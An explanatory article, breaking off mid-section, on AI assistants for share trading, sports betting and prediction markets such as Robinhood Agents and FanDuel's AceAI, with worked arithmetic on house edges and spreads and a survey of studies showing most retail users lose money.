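# AI assistants for trading, betting and forecasting where most users lose money

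## What the assistants do and what they promise

An AI assistant for trading or betting is software, built on an AI model, that explains, recommends or carries out trades, bets or forecasts for its user. Stockbrokers, sportsbooks (companies that take bets on sport) and independent software firms offer such assistants. Most customers are retail users, meaning private people who trade or bet with their own money. Trading firms have run automated strategies for decades, but a private person who wanted one needed programming skill and a data feed. In 2025 and 2026 large consumer companies began putting similar tools into phone apps, where a customer types an instruction in ordinary English and gets back a filled-in betslip or a completed trade.

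Advertisements compare these products to the tools that hedge funds and banks use, but the customers are entering markets where most people like them lose money. Any such assistant should therefore be judged by whether its users end up better off than they would have been without it.

### The bets and trades themselves

The expected value of a bet is the average amount it would earn or lose if it were repeated many times. Suppose a sportsbook takes $10 bets on a coin toss and pays winners a profit of $9.09. The bettor gains $9.09 half the time and loses $10 half the time, so the expected value is 0.5 × $9.09 − 0.5 × $10, a loss of about 45 cents. That loss, 4.5% of the stake, is the house edge. To break even at these odds, the bettor would have to call 52.4% of the tosses correctly.

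A parlay joins several bets into one that pays only if all of them win. A parlay on two of those coin tosses has a one in four chance of winning. A fair sportsbook would return $40 on a winning $10 bet. One that multiplies its odds on the two tosses returns about $36.45, which nearly doubles its edge, to 8.9%. An event contract is also a bet. It trades on an exchange called a prediction market and pays a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens. Someone who pays 40 cents for a $1 contract on rain in Chicago tomorrow gains 60 cents if it rains and loses the 40 cents if it doesn't.

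In financial markets the cost of taking part is harder to see. A trader who buys a share for $10.02 and sells it a second later may get only $10.00. The two-cent difference is the spread, and on 100 shares it costs the trader $2. The other party to both trades is often a market maker, a firm that quotes buying and selling prices all day and earns the spread, which here is the $2.

Leverage means holding a position larger than the trader's own money could buy. With $1,000 and leverage of five to one, a trader holds $5,000 of shares, so a 10% fall costs $500, half the trader's money. A contract for difference, or CFD, is a leveraged bet with a broker on the change in an asset's price, and the customer never owns the asset. If a customer deposits $200 for a CFD on $1,000 of shares, the broker pays the customer $30 when the shares rise 3%, and the customer loses $30, or 15% of the deposit, when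 they fall 3%.

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a fixed date. For example, when a share trades at $50, someone might pay $2 for the right to buy it at $55 within a month. If the share ends the month at $54, the buyer loses the whole $2 despite having correctly bet that the price would rise. A benchmark is a simple alternative used to judge a result. If an account gained 6% in a year when a fund holding the whole stock market gained 10%, its owner made money but would have made more in the fund.

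### Explaining, recommending and executing

The products differ mainly in how much of the trade or bet they leave to the user. A research chatbot fetches statistics or summarises news about a company, and the user decides what to make of them. A bet picker recommends a bet, which the user only has to accept and place. An agent can place the trade or bet itself, with or without the user's approval of each one.

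One piece of software can do all of this. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American stockbroking app, gives sample instructions for an AI agent, with "ROAR" standing in for any share. In these samples, the user asks why ROAR is up today, or requests a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain and leaves the choice of shares to the agent. The user can also tell the agent to buy $100 of ROAR whenever it drops 2% or more in a day, in which case the user chooses the rule and the agent does the buying.

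General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit the same pattern. When someone asks a chatbot which shares look cheap and then types the order into a broker's app, the chatbot only recommends, and the broker may never know it was involved. The same chatbot becomes an agent when the user connects it to the brokerage account, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs take actions on outside services. Robinhood gives instructions for linking ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and several others.

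### Robinhood Agents

Robinhood (2026) first opened its platform to outside AI agents on 27 May 2026. That version suited people who already had an agent and knew how to connect it. On 29 September, at its summit for active traders in Houston, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which are built into the app and need no linking. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated "agentic account" and picks an AI model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for *Fortune* in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The user could then type an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Luna, the cheaper OpenAI model, is free until the end of 2026. For the others, customers pay the standard rate per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill. Executives told Roberts that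 this cost would be negligible for most transactions. That is probably true of a simple share purchase, but less obviously so of an agent that monitors the news all night.

Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company announced that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers".

The separate account is the main safeguard. An agent can spend only the money that the customer has moved into this agentic account, so a misread instruction could empty it but not the rest of the portfolio. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. An outside agent connected through MCP can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, though it can trade only in the agentic one. According to the comparison site Finder, agents could at first trade only shares and can now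 also trade options and crypto, but not futures, event contracts or options orders that combine several positions.

By default, the in-app agents need the customer's approval for each trade. The customer sees this setting during setup and can change it at any time. Finder notes that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents after the September launch, and an outside agent told to act alone can trade without confirmation.

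The default will matter more once Loops arrive. A Loop is a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. In Robinhood's examples, one agent checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, and another runs an overnight strategy "to look for opportunities while you sleep". Loops had not launched in September, and the company's product page lists them as coming soon. A sleeping customer cannot approve trades, so anyone who wants an overnight Loop to trade, rather than leave suggestions for the morning, has a strong reason to switch trade approvals off.

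Users can also buy Agent Apps, subscriptions that feed an agent extra data. Eleven companies signed up to offer them, and each app comes with a free month. Nasdaq charges $10 a month for a feed on investor sentiment and positioning. Unusual Whales charges $30 to flag odd activity in the options market, Quiver Quantitative charges $10 to track the trades of members of Congress, and Visual Crossing charges $5 for weather forecasts to use in betting on disrupted supply chains. The nine apps with published prices cost $103 a month together, but even one is a significant expense for a small account. A $10 app costs $120 a year, so an agent trading a $1,000 account has to earn 12% just to cover it. Net return, the gain or loss after all such costs, is what matters to the user. Robinhood earns money when customers trade, and growth in options and event contracts helped bring its third-quarter revenue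 to a record, EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) reports.

Robinhood's agentic accounts have grown quickly from a small base. Customers opened more than 70,000 in the first weeks after the May launch, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by 29 September. A Finder guide written after the September launch cites later Robinhood figures of about 200,000 accounts and over $1.6 billion in trades. That is about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers and about $8,000 in trades per account.

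Robinhood said in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" 30 million times a day, but a tool use can be just a price check. Thirty million one-dollar trades a day would exceed $1.6 billion in under two months, so nearly all of the tool uses must be lookups.

### Betting assistants and prediction-market agents

FanDuel, one of the largest American sportsbooks, released its chatbot AceAI in early 2025 to about 1% of its customers. Daily Racing Form reported at the time that AceAI covered only American football and basketball, and could respond to requests such as "Create a parlay of Lamar Jackson anytime touchdown scorer plus Jayson Tatum 6+ assists". In a presentation titled *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), FanDuel told the Massachusetts gambling regulator that AceAI supplies statistics for research and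 generates betslips from ordinary language. The company also said AceAI is designed not to give any guidance, recommendation or advice to make a specific bet.

By that description AceAI explains and does clerical work, but in practice it comes close to recommending bets. ZenML's *AI-Powered Betting Assistant for Sports Wagering Platform* (2025), a summary of a talk about the system, describes how the chatbot responds to a customer who types only the word "bets" by asking which sport, then which game, then which player, until it arrives at something to bet on. If a customer asks for a parlay during a live game, which the chatbot does not build, it offers single bets instead. But a message such as "I'm going to lose my house" triggers a fixed reply that points to help with problem gambling.

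According to ZenML, AceAI was built because customers were leaving the app to do their research on Google or TikTok, where they got distracted and missed the chance to bet. AceAI keeps them in the app, and it cut the time needed to build a complex parlay from hours to seconds.

Public figures suggest that use of FanDuel's AceAI has been modest. *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*, from HelloRookie, a site that promotes sportsbooks' offers, gives that total for the weeks before the football World Cup of June 2026. By comparison, FanDuel took 16.6 million bets on Super Bowl Sunday 2025 alone. The company has still continued with AI, and *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026) reports AI research tools across its sportsbook app from September. Horse racing has a similar product in Paddock PRO, a conversational assistant that draws on more than five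 hundred statistics and, according to its technology supplier AWS, remembers a bettor's earlier questions.

The subscription bet pickers are more forthright, since they sell picks. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, a survey of the field from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Rithmm, which lets users build their own "prediction models" without writing code and concentrates on bets about individual players. Its plans start at $30 a month. Monster.bet charges $77 a month for a chatbot that gathers sports data from the web, while the firm's own algorithm predicts the winners. These fees are large relative to ordinary stakes. Someone who bets $100 a week stakes $5,200 a year, and would need a profit of nearly 18% on those stakes to pay for Monster.bet, or about 7% to pay for Rithmm's cheapest plan.

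Agents that place sports bets are rarer, partly because AI agents have limited access to bank accounts and payment services. Sire gets round this with a crypto wallet. Its agents can bet during a tennis match, for example on a second ace as soon as the first has landed. Customers buy shares in the whole pool of bets and divide any profits, which makes Sire more like a small investment fund than a betting tool. The blockchain company Zilliqa gave up on Ava, an agent for picking winning horses, because coordinating the agent, the wallet and the betting sites took too long. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* reports that another agent, WagerGPT, "collapsed under inflated promises".

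On prediction markets the payment problem is smaller, because the user already holds a funded account. Finder reports that the broker Webull lets customers connect an outside agent that can trade event contracts. The agent's only task there is to forecast. Buying the Chicago rain contract at 40 cents makes sense only if the true chance of rain exceeds 40% by enough to cover fees, so the agent has to estimate that chance more accurately than the people who set the price.

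### What the companies promise

Robinhood titled its September announcement "Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket". Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, spoke of "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms" (quant firms trade on mathematical models). The Agent Apps would give agents "an even greater edge". Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president of product management, made the strongest claim, saying "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood." FanDuel's Jon Sadow said more mildly that the company's data would "empower" customers "to make educated decisions".

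Nearly all of this describes access, and the description may well be fair. "Edge" and "disadvantage" hint at results, but neither word comes with a figure for customers' results. In the risk text on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood warns that strategies may perform poorly and be difficult to stop in real time, and that customers may lose their entire investment. It does not vouch for the accuracy or suitability of anything an agent produces, and does not consider hosting an agent to be giving advice. In the weeks after the May launch, The Information treated the size of any edge as an open question on which Robinhood's own revenue prospects depended.

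A tool can let people do more without improving their results. With a parlay builder, a bettor can assemble the earlier parlay on two coin tosses in ten seconds instead of an evening. The bet and its price are the same either way, and the expected loss is about 89 cents on a $10 stake. The time saved is a real benefit, but if the bettor uses it to build nine more parlays like this one, the expected loss rises to almost $9. The expected loss could also fall, if research turns up a good reason not to bet. Counts of accounts and queries don't show which outcome is more common, because that depends on what the same people would have done, and lost, without the assistant.

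## Why most users lose, and how many do

Judging an assistant's effect on its users requires knowing how people do without it. Most retail users lose money at betting and short-term trading, and they don't have to be bad at it to lose. Someone who picks bets or trades at random loses, on average, the cost of taking part, which grows with every bet or trade.

### Break-even rates and parlays

American sportsbooks typically ask a bettor to risk $110 to win $100 when two outcomes are equally likely. If the bettor wins a share p of such bets, the average result per bet is p × $100 − (1 − p) × $110. This is zero when p = 110/210, so the break-even rate is 52.4%. A bettor who wins half the time loses an average of $5 per bet, or 4.5% of the stake, which is the house edge. One who wins 55% of the time gains an average of $5.50 per bet, or 5% of the stake.

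Those two bettors differ by only five wins in a hundred, and luck can hide the difference for a long time. If a large group of people bet on coin tosses at these odds, always with the same stake, 62% of them would be behind after ten bets each, 69% after 100 and 93% after 1,000, with no change in their skill. The share of losers in a group therefore depends heavily on how many bets its members have placed, which matters when comparing the loss rates below.

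A parlay compounds the sportsbook's edge. At standard odds, a winning $1 bet returns $1.909, including the stake, so a $1 bet on a fair coin toss returns 95.45 cents on average. If the sportsbook sets the parlay's payout by multiplying the odds of the individual bets, a $1 parlay on n tosses returns 0.9545ⁿ dollars on average.

| Coin tosses in the parlay | Chance of winning | Fair return on $10 | Return at the sportsbook's odds | House edge |
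|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20 | $19.09 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 25% | $40 | $36.45 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 6.25% | $160 | $132.83 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | $640 | $484.13 | 24.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | $10,240 | $6,430.81 | 37.2% |

Skill would compound too. Someone who really won 55% of single bets would expect to gain 5% on each, and almost 22% on a parlay of four. But the formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. A quarterback throwing for many yards and his team winning tend to happen together, and the sportsbook sets a separate price for a bet that combines them. The bettor then has no simple way to work out the edge.

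### Sharpe's arithmetic and the cost of turnover

Unlike bettors, all shareholders can gain at once, because companies earn profits. In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe explained why trading shares still costs investors money as a group. Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 10% in a year. Index funds, which hold each company's shares in proportion to its market value, own $40 billion and gain $4 billion. All other investors, whom Sharpe called active, own the remaining $60 billion and divide the remaining $6 billion gain, which is also 10%. One active investor can beat the market only if another trails it. Active investors pay more in costs, so their average return after costs must be lower than the index funds'.

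This is true in good years and bad ones, but only of the average actively invested dollar. Sharpe's active investors include hedge funds and pension funds as well as retail investors, so retail investors as a group could beat the market if the professionals fell behind it.

An active investor's trading costs depend on turnover, the amount traded relative to the size of the account. The two-cent spread in the earlier example is about 0.2% of the share's price, so replacing every holding once a year costs about 0.2% of the account. Doing so every week costs about 10% a year, and doing so every trading day costs nearly 40%. The most heavily traded shares have much narrower spreads, and many brokers have stopped charging commission. But leverage raises the cost relative to the trader's own money. A trader who holds $5,000 of shares with $1,000 of their own money pays the spread on the full $5,000,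 so a 0.2% spread costs 1% of that $1,000 each time.

### Markets without a house

Prediction markets have no bookmaker setting the odds. Davis-Diver, in *The American Prospect*, quotes the website of Kalshi, the largest American prediction market: "We don't win when our customers lose." Before fees, one trader's gain on an event contract equals another's loss, so traders as a group break even.

Fees turn this into a loss. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied Kalshi from its launch in 2021 to April 2025. During that period, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee on a 50-cent contract was 1.75 cents. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, from How Gambling Works, applies this fee to 100 contracts on a fair coin toss. The buyer risks $51.75 to win $48.25, so the expected loss is 3.4% of the amount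 risked, less than the 4.5% a sportsbook takes at standard odds.

As a share of the price, however, the fee is highest on unlikely events. Dividing the fee by the price P gives 0.07 × (1 − P), which is 6.3% for a 10-cent contract and 0.7% for a 90-cent one. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* has a theoretical model with a similar pattern, where prices would be exactly right without fees. Even in that model, people who back long shots lose the most after fees.

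The other reason users lose is who they trade against. A "maker" posts an offer to trade at a stated price and waits, and a "taker" accepts it. Someone who taps "buy" in an app is usually a taker. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, and found that successful traders tended to be makers and unsuccessful ones takers.

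In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to work out how makers earn their money. In contracts about a single person or company, makers won 63.4% of the time. They gained 16.34 cents per contract when they won and lost 23.13 cents when they lost, for an average profit of 1.91 cents. In contracts on broad subjects such as inflation or a stock index, their average profit was 0.82 cents per contract. Makers profited mainly because optimistic takers paid too much for Yes in markets that mostly ended in No, and not just on long shots.

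Makers earn this even though some takers know more than they do. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, members of a student fraternity heard about Jeff Bezos's plans and bet that he would not attend, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers lose money to such traders. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, they recover it from optimistic takers, so an ordinary user who overpays for Yes helps cover the winnings of better-informed traders.

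Many makers are professionals. Davis-Diver reports that Kalshi offers its market makers fee discounts and special tools for managing risk, and that its affiliate, Kalshi Trading, makes markets on the exchange. Flutter, FanDuel's parent company, earned $6 million from market making in the second quarter of 2026. But in a statement quoted by Bartlett and O'Hara, Kalshi said that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids. More than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest. Posting offers doesn't guarantee a profit, either. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), by three of Akey's co-authors, reports that the biggest losers on Polymarket also acted as market makers.

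### How much takers lose

Bürgi and colleagues calculated returns on 46,282 Kalshi contracts at various dates before closing. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers at more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists have observed this pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, in horse racing for decades. The average return was −31.5% for takers, who accept existing offers, and −9.6% for makers, who post them.

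Both sides can show such large average losses while trading with each other because these averages count every contract equally, whatever it cost. Suppose Yes costs 5 cents and No costs 95 cents, and the event happens 3% of the time. The buyer of Yes loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the price. The buyer of No gains the same 2 cents, or about 2% of the price. The average of the two percentages is a loss of 19%, though the two buyers together have lost nothing.

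Takers' losses are much smaller as a share of the money traded. Davis-Diver cites a study in which Kalshi takers lost 1.12% per trade and makers gained the same. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and 15 May 2026, or about 1.8% of the $32 billion traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses. The institute treats takers as ordinary users and makers as professionals, which is only roughly right, because a hedge fund that accepts an offer counts as an ordinary user and a hobbyist who posts one counts as a professional.

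A taker who mostly buys long shots or parlays can lose far more than 1.8%. Retail users lost about $117 million on Kalshi parlays between January and April 2026, according to an analysis by the sports business site Sportico. The Roosevelt Institute cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of the money they bet, against 5% for the median sportsbook user. The equity researcher Jordan Bender looked at people's first three months and found that the worst-performing quarter lost 28 cents per dollar on Kalshi, against 11 cents on other gambling sites. Kalshi attacked Bender's report. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis in which Polymarket users lost at roughly the same rate as online gamblers in figures from the UK regulator. None of these comparisons suggests that the absence of a house helps ordinary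 users.

### The record for shares, futures and CFDs

The best-known study of private investors is *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean. They followed 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996, when the market returned 17.9% a year. After costs, the average household earned 16.4% a year, and the fifth that traded most earned 11.4%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well, so the difference came almost entirely from trading costs. Buying and later selling a share cost these households roughly 4% in commission and spread, far more than most American investors pay now.

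Barber and Odean's households earned less than a benchmark, but nearly everyone who owned American shares in those years made money. In the studies of day trading and derivatives that follow, people lost money outright.

Taiwan's stock exchange kept a complete record of who made every trade. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), Barber, Odean and two colleagues used the records for 1995 to 1999 and found that trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year. Almost all of this loss came from aggressive orders, which accept a price someone else has posted, as Kalshi's takers do. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), by the same team, studied Taiwanese day traders from 1992 to 2006 and estimated that less than 1% could reliably profit after fees. The 500 best performers in one year went on to earn good returns in the next, so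 a few traders do have skill.

In *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti tracked everyone who took up day trading in Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Among those who kept at it for at least 300 days, 97% lost money and about 1% earned more than the minimum wage. Trading for longer gives costs more time to outweigh luck, even if the people who persist are better traders.

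The largest recent study is from India, where the securities regulator, SEBI, reported in July 2025 that 91% of individuals who traded equity derivatives (options and futures on shares and share indices) lost money in the year to March 2025. Their net losses came to about 1.06 trillion rupees, or roughly $12 billion, 41% more than the year before. A SEBI study from September 2024 found that 93% had lost money over the previous three years. The same study found that, on the other side of the market, foreign investment funds and firms trading with their own money made at least 96% of their profits through automated trading in the year to March 2024.

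In Europe, brokers must publish the share of their retail CFD accounts that lost money over the past 12 months. Finance Magnates' *70% of Prediction Market Traders Are Capital Donors, Matching CFD Losses* gives a range of 62% to 82% across brokers. Each losing account counts equally, whether it lost €5 or €50,000.

### Counting the losers on Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, and many people have used these records to count how many users lose money. In three large counts, the share was about 70%. These are the analysis in Finance Magnates, a London Business School and Yale study described in Futurism's *Crowd Control*, and the Akey study, whose figure comes from BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. All three use the same public trades, so they don't independently confirm one another.

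Other counts put the share of users who lose money higher or lower. It is more than 80% in The Motley Fool's *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (2026) and in analyst Andrey Sergeenkov's work, reported in Blockport's *Most Polymarket Traders Lose Money; 0.04% Took $3.7B*. The lowest figures come from Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) and from a count of bets on November's congressional elections, reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

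Kalshi doesn't publish individual users' results, but Futurism's *Getting Hosed* (2026) reports that a company spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* there were 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one, so about 74% were unprofitable. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) analyses anonymised data that Kalshi gave researchers on its 2024 election markets. *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (Scripps News, 2026) reports on a survey.

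| Source of the count | Who and when | Share that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues | Polymarket users since 2022 | 69% |
| Finance Magnates | 1.73 million Polymarket addresses, up to 28 December 2025 | 70% |
| London Business School and Yale, in Futurism | 1.7 million Polymarket accounts | Just over two-thirds |
| Sergeenkov, in Blockport | 2.5 million Polymarket wallets, published April 2026 | 84% made no profit |
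| The Motley Fool | About 313,000 Polymarket wallets, 210 large markets in 2025 | 82% |
| Pew Research Center | 11,989 active Polymarket accounts, six weeks in May and June 2026 | 56% |
| CBS News | Polymarket accounts betting on the 2026 midterms | More than half |
| Kalshi, in Futurism | Kalshi users | 74% |
| Crane and Strumpf | Kalshi's election markets, 4 October to 5 November 2024 | 58% made no profit |
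| Scripps News | Prediction-market users answering a survey | Nearly 80% |

Estimates differ partly because many accounts barely won or lost anything. In The Motley Fool's sample, the median result was a loss of 16 cents, and about 95% of wallets finished within $100 of zero, so small changes in accounting can turn thousands of winners into losers. Sergeenkov's 84% is the share that had made no profit, including anyone who exactly broke even. He also adjusted for splits and merges, in which a Polymarket user converts a dollar into a Yes and a No token or turns the pair back into a dollar. He said this adjustment helped explain why his figure was higher than an earlier estimate of about 70%.

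The samples also differ. Pew began with accounts that had recently traded on ten busy events, which favours regular users over people who tried the site once and left. The median account in its study made 46 trades in six weeks, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. More people also stay ahead by luck over six weeks than over a longer period. The busiest accounts did worse than the typical one. Among those with at least 1,000 trades, the median loss was about $140, and 33% lost more than $1,000 while 27% gained more than $1,000. Heavy traders may differ from others in many ways, so the extra trading may not have caused the losses. The Motley Fool found that wallets that spent more lost less often. Of those that spent at least $10, 84% lost, compared with 73% of those that spent at least $1,000.

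Counting wallets is also an imperfect way to count people. As *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may use several wallets, and several people may share one. Someone who wins $50 in one wallet and loses $80 in another is counted as one winner and one loser. A Bloomberg analysis found that bots made up 5% of wallets but 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto. Surveys count people, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

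Loss rates from a single event are the least reliable, because they depend so much on who won. In Crane and Strumpf's data, 41.7% of Kalshi's election traders finished in profit. The share was 50.6% in postcodes that voted more than 60% Republican and 33.7% in those that voted less than 40% Republican. Crane and Strumpf concluded that traders in Republican areas did better because they had bought more Trump contracts in an election Trump won, not because they were better forecasters. Once they accounted for which side each trader had taken, location explained almost none of the difference in returns. People who made only one trade mostly bet on Harris. They paid prices that implied a 44% chance of winning and won 27.5% of the time. If Harris had won, most of them would have made money with the same judgement.

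In the Akey study, 69% of users lost money, so at most 31% can have gained. But an article in Investments & Wealth Review by three of the same researchers gives the share in profit as about 40%. The two may have used different dates or treated unfinished bets differently, but neither explains the discrepancy.

About 70% seems a reasonable estimate of the share of Polymarket users who lose money. At least two of the counts behind it each cover several years of trading and well over a million accounts, and Kalshi's own figure of 74% is close. The true share could be higher, since Sergeenkov's count covers more wallets and adjusts for splits and merges, but his 84% also includes wallets that broke even. Most of the losses are small. Bloomberg examined 2 million wallets active since the start of 2025, and almost half made or lost less than $10, according to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose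 Money as Top Accounts Win Big*. More than 100,000 of them, about one in twenty, lost at least $1,000, nearly double the number that gained as much.

Most of the winnings, by contrast, go to very few accounts. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Some of these users were surely lucky. To separate luck from skill, the London Business School and Yale study checked whether each account won consistently, and found that only 3.14% of accounts predicted better than chance could explain.

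### The year individual investors beat the index

Recent stock-market results seem to contradict this record. *Individual investors' impact on Wall Street grows* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that individual investors outperformed SPY and QQQ, large index funds that follow the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, in 2025. Individuals traded $5.4 trillion of shares and funds that year, 47% more than in 2024. In November 2025, Joe Mazzola, a strategist at the broker Charles Schwab, told the firm's clients at an event that retail investors' money is "not dumb money anymore".

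Sharpe's arithmetic allows this, provided other active investors did worse. A plausible explanation is that individuals bought after prices fell. When President Trump's tariff announcement sent the S&P 500 down more than 10% in two days in April 2025, they bought over $5 billion of shares, and prices then recovered. Buying after a fall has worked well in recent years because the market has kept rising, with only three losing years for the S&P 500 since 2015. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers, another broker, warned in the same article that the habit had become "sort of mechanical" for many investors. A single good year for the strategy is weak evidence of skill. Veiga also doesn't give the size of the lead, so it's unclear how much of it would remain after trading costs.

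Even a large lead would reveal little about the typical account, because larger accounts have more effect on the total return but not on the share of people who lose money. Suppose one investor has $910,000 and gains 20%, while nine others have $10,000 each and lose 10%. Together they gain $173,000 on $1 million, or 17.3%. If the index returned 15% that year, they would have beaten it as a group although nine out of ten lost money. Real accounts may not be this unequal. The typical user can also do better than the total suggests. In Pew's data, the typical Polymarket user roughly broke even, while a minority lost thousands.

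The 2025 result also covers something different from most of the losses above. People who hold a broad range of shares for years receive part of the companies' profits. The Motley Fool calculates that the S&P 500 has returned 9.98% a year since 1928, before inflation, a rate that turns $1,000 into $6,703 over 20 years. Day traders own the same shares but receive very little of this return, because 10% a year is only about 0.04% per trading day, a fifth of the 0.2% spread in the earlier example. To make money, they have to predict prices well enough to cover the difference.

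Options and event contracts lack even that small advantage, because any gain for the buyer is a loss for the seller. Individuals traded about $650 billion of options in 2025, according to Veiga, and could lose money on them while their shares did well. Veiga interviewed a high-school student who bought $148 of Nvidia options in January 2025 and made $200 the same day, but lost between $600 and $800 in July.

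A sportsbook makes money only if its average bettor loses. Some bettors accept this as the price of an evening's entertainment, but many expect to make money. The result a user can expect without any help from an AI assistant therefore depends on the activity. Robinhood's agents can carry out a plan to buy shares every month and keep them, which gives the user a good chance of making money even if the agent adds nothing to the return. If the user asks the same agent to trade options every day, its trades must earn enough to cover the costs before the user makes any money.

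## How overconfidence causes losses and what an assistant does to it

Costs explain why random trading loses money, but not why people who are losing carry on. Some enjoy it. Others are overconfident. They believe their judgement is better or more precise than it is, so they expect to cover their costs, but on average they don't. An AI assistant could strengthen that belief or correct it. The evidence comes partly from investors and bettors, and partly from experiments on puzzles and other tasks unrelated to money.

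### Rank, precision and control

Many people overrate how they compare with others. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (Barber and Odean, 2002) cites 13 surveys in which the average investor expected their own portfolio to return 15% over the next year and the market to return 13%. Investors as a group can't beat the market they make up, as Sharpe showed with simple arithmetic.

A person can also be too sure of a single forecast, however they rank themselves against others. Suppose a trader predicts price ranges for many shares and is 90% sure of each range. If only 60% of the prices fall within their ranges, the trader has overestimated how precise the forecasts are. Psychologists would call this poor calibration, because the trader's confidence doesn't match how often they are right.

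*The Internet and the Investor* (Barber and Odean, 2001) argued that placing trades directly, without a broker, can give investors an exaggerated sense of control over outcomes that depend largely on chance. Choosing the outcomes in a parlay might do the same for a bettor, although the choice doesn't affect the games.

These errors need different corrections. A user who learns that about 70% of Polymarket accounts lose money may become more modest about how they rank against other traders but still be far too confident in their forecast of whether it will rain tomorrow.

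### How overrated information leads to losses

Odean (1998), in *Volume, Volatility, Price and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average*, modelled markets in which people overrate their own information. A simplified example shows how this costs them money. A share trades at $50, and its true value typically differs from the price by about $2. A trader's research puts the value at $55, but such research is typically off by $4. The trader should therefore give it a weight of only 2² / (2² + 4²), or 0.2, and move a fifth of the way from $50 to $55, to $51. A trader who thinks the research is typically off by only $2 gives it a weight of 0.5 and arrives at $52.50.

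If buying and later selling the share costs $1.50, the well-calibrated trader doesn't buy it. The overconfident trader buys it expecting to make $1 and loses 50 cents on average. Although the research contains real information, the overconfident trader loses money by trusting it too much.

Overconfidence would still hurt traders if trading were free. By a standard formula, the size of a position should be proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance, a measure of risk. The overconfident trader overrates the gain and underrates the risk, and so buys four times as many shares as the well-calibrated one. Without trading costs, the larger position makes money on average, but the extra risk outweighs the benefit. In every market Odean modelled, overconfidence lowered expected utility, which takes account of risk as well as money, and raised expected trading volume. This held whether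 the overconfident people were ordinary traders, an insider or market makers.

Simon Gervais and Odean, in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), modelled how traders become overconfident. The traders in the model infer their ability from their results but take too much credit for their successes. Overconfidence therefore grows early in a trader's career and fades as the record gets longer. Many people will win early by luck alone, just as about 31 of 1,000 people predicting coin tosses will get the first five right. People who lose early are more likely to quit, so many of those who remain are confident because they were lucky.

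### Overconfidence in brokerage accounts

In *Boys will be Boys*, Barber and Odean (2001) used gender as a stand-in for overconfidence, because brokerage records don't measure confidence and psychologists had found men to be more overconfident than women about finance. They studied the accounts of over 35,000 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1997. Men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. Both groups lost by trading, and "men simply do so more often", Barber and Odean said in UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*.

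This fits the theory, but gender is a crude proxy for confidence, since men may also trade more because more of them enjoy trading. Dorn and Sengmueller (2009) found that customers of a German broker who said they enjoyed gambling had twice the turnover of their peers.

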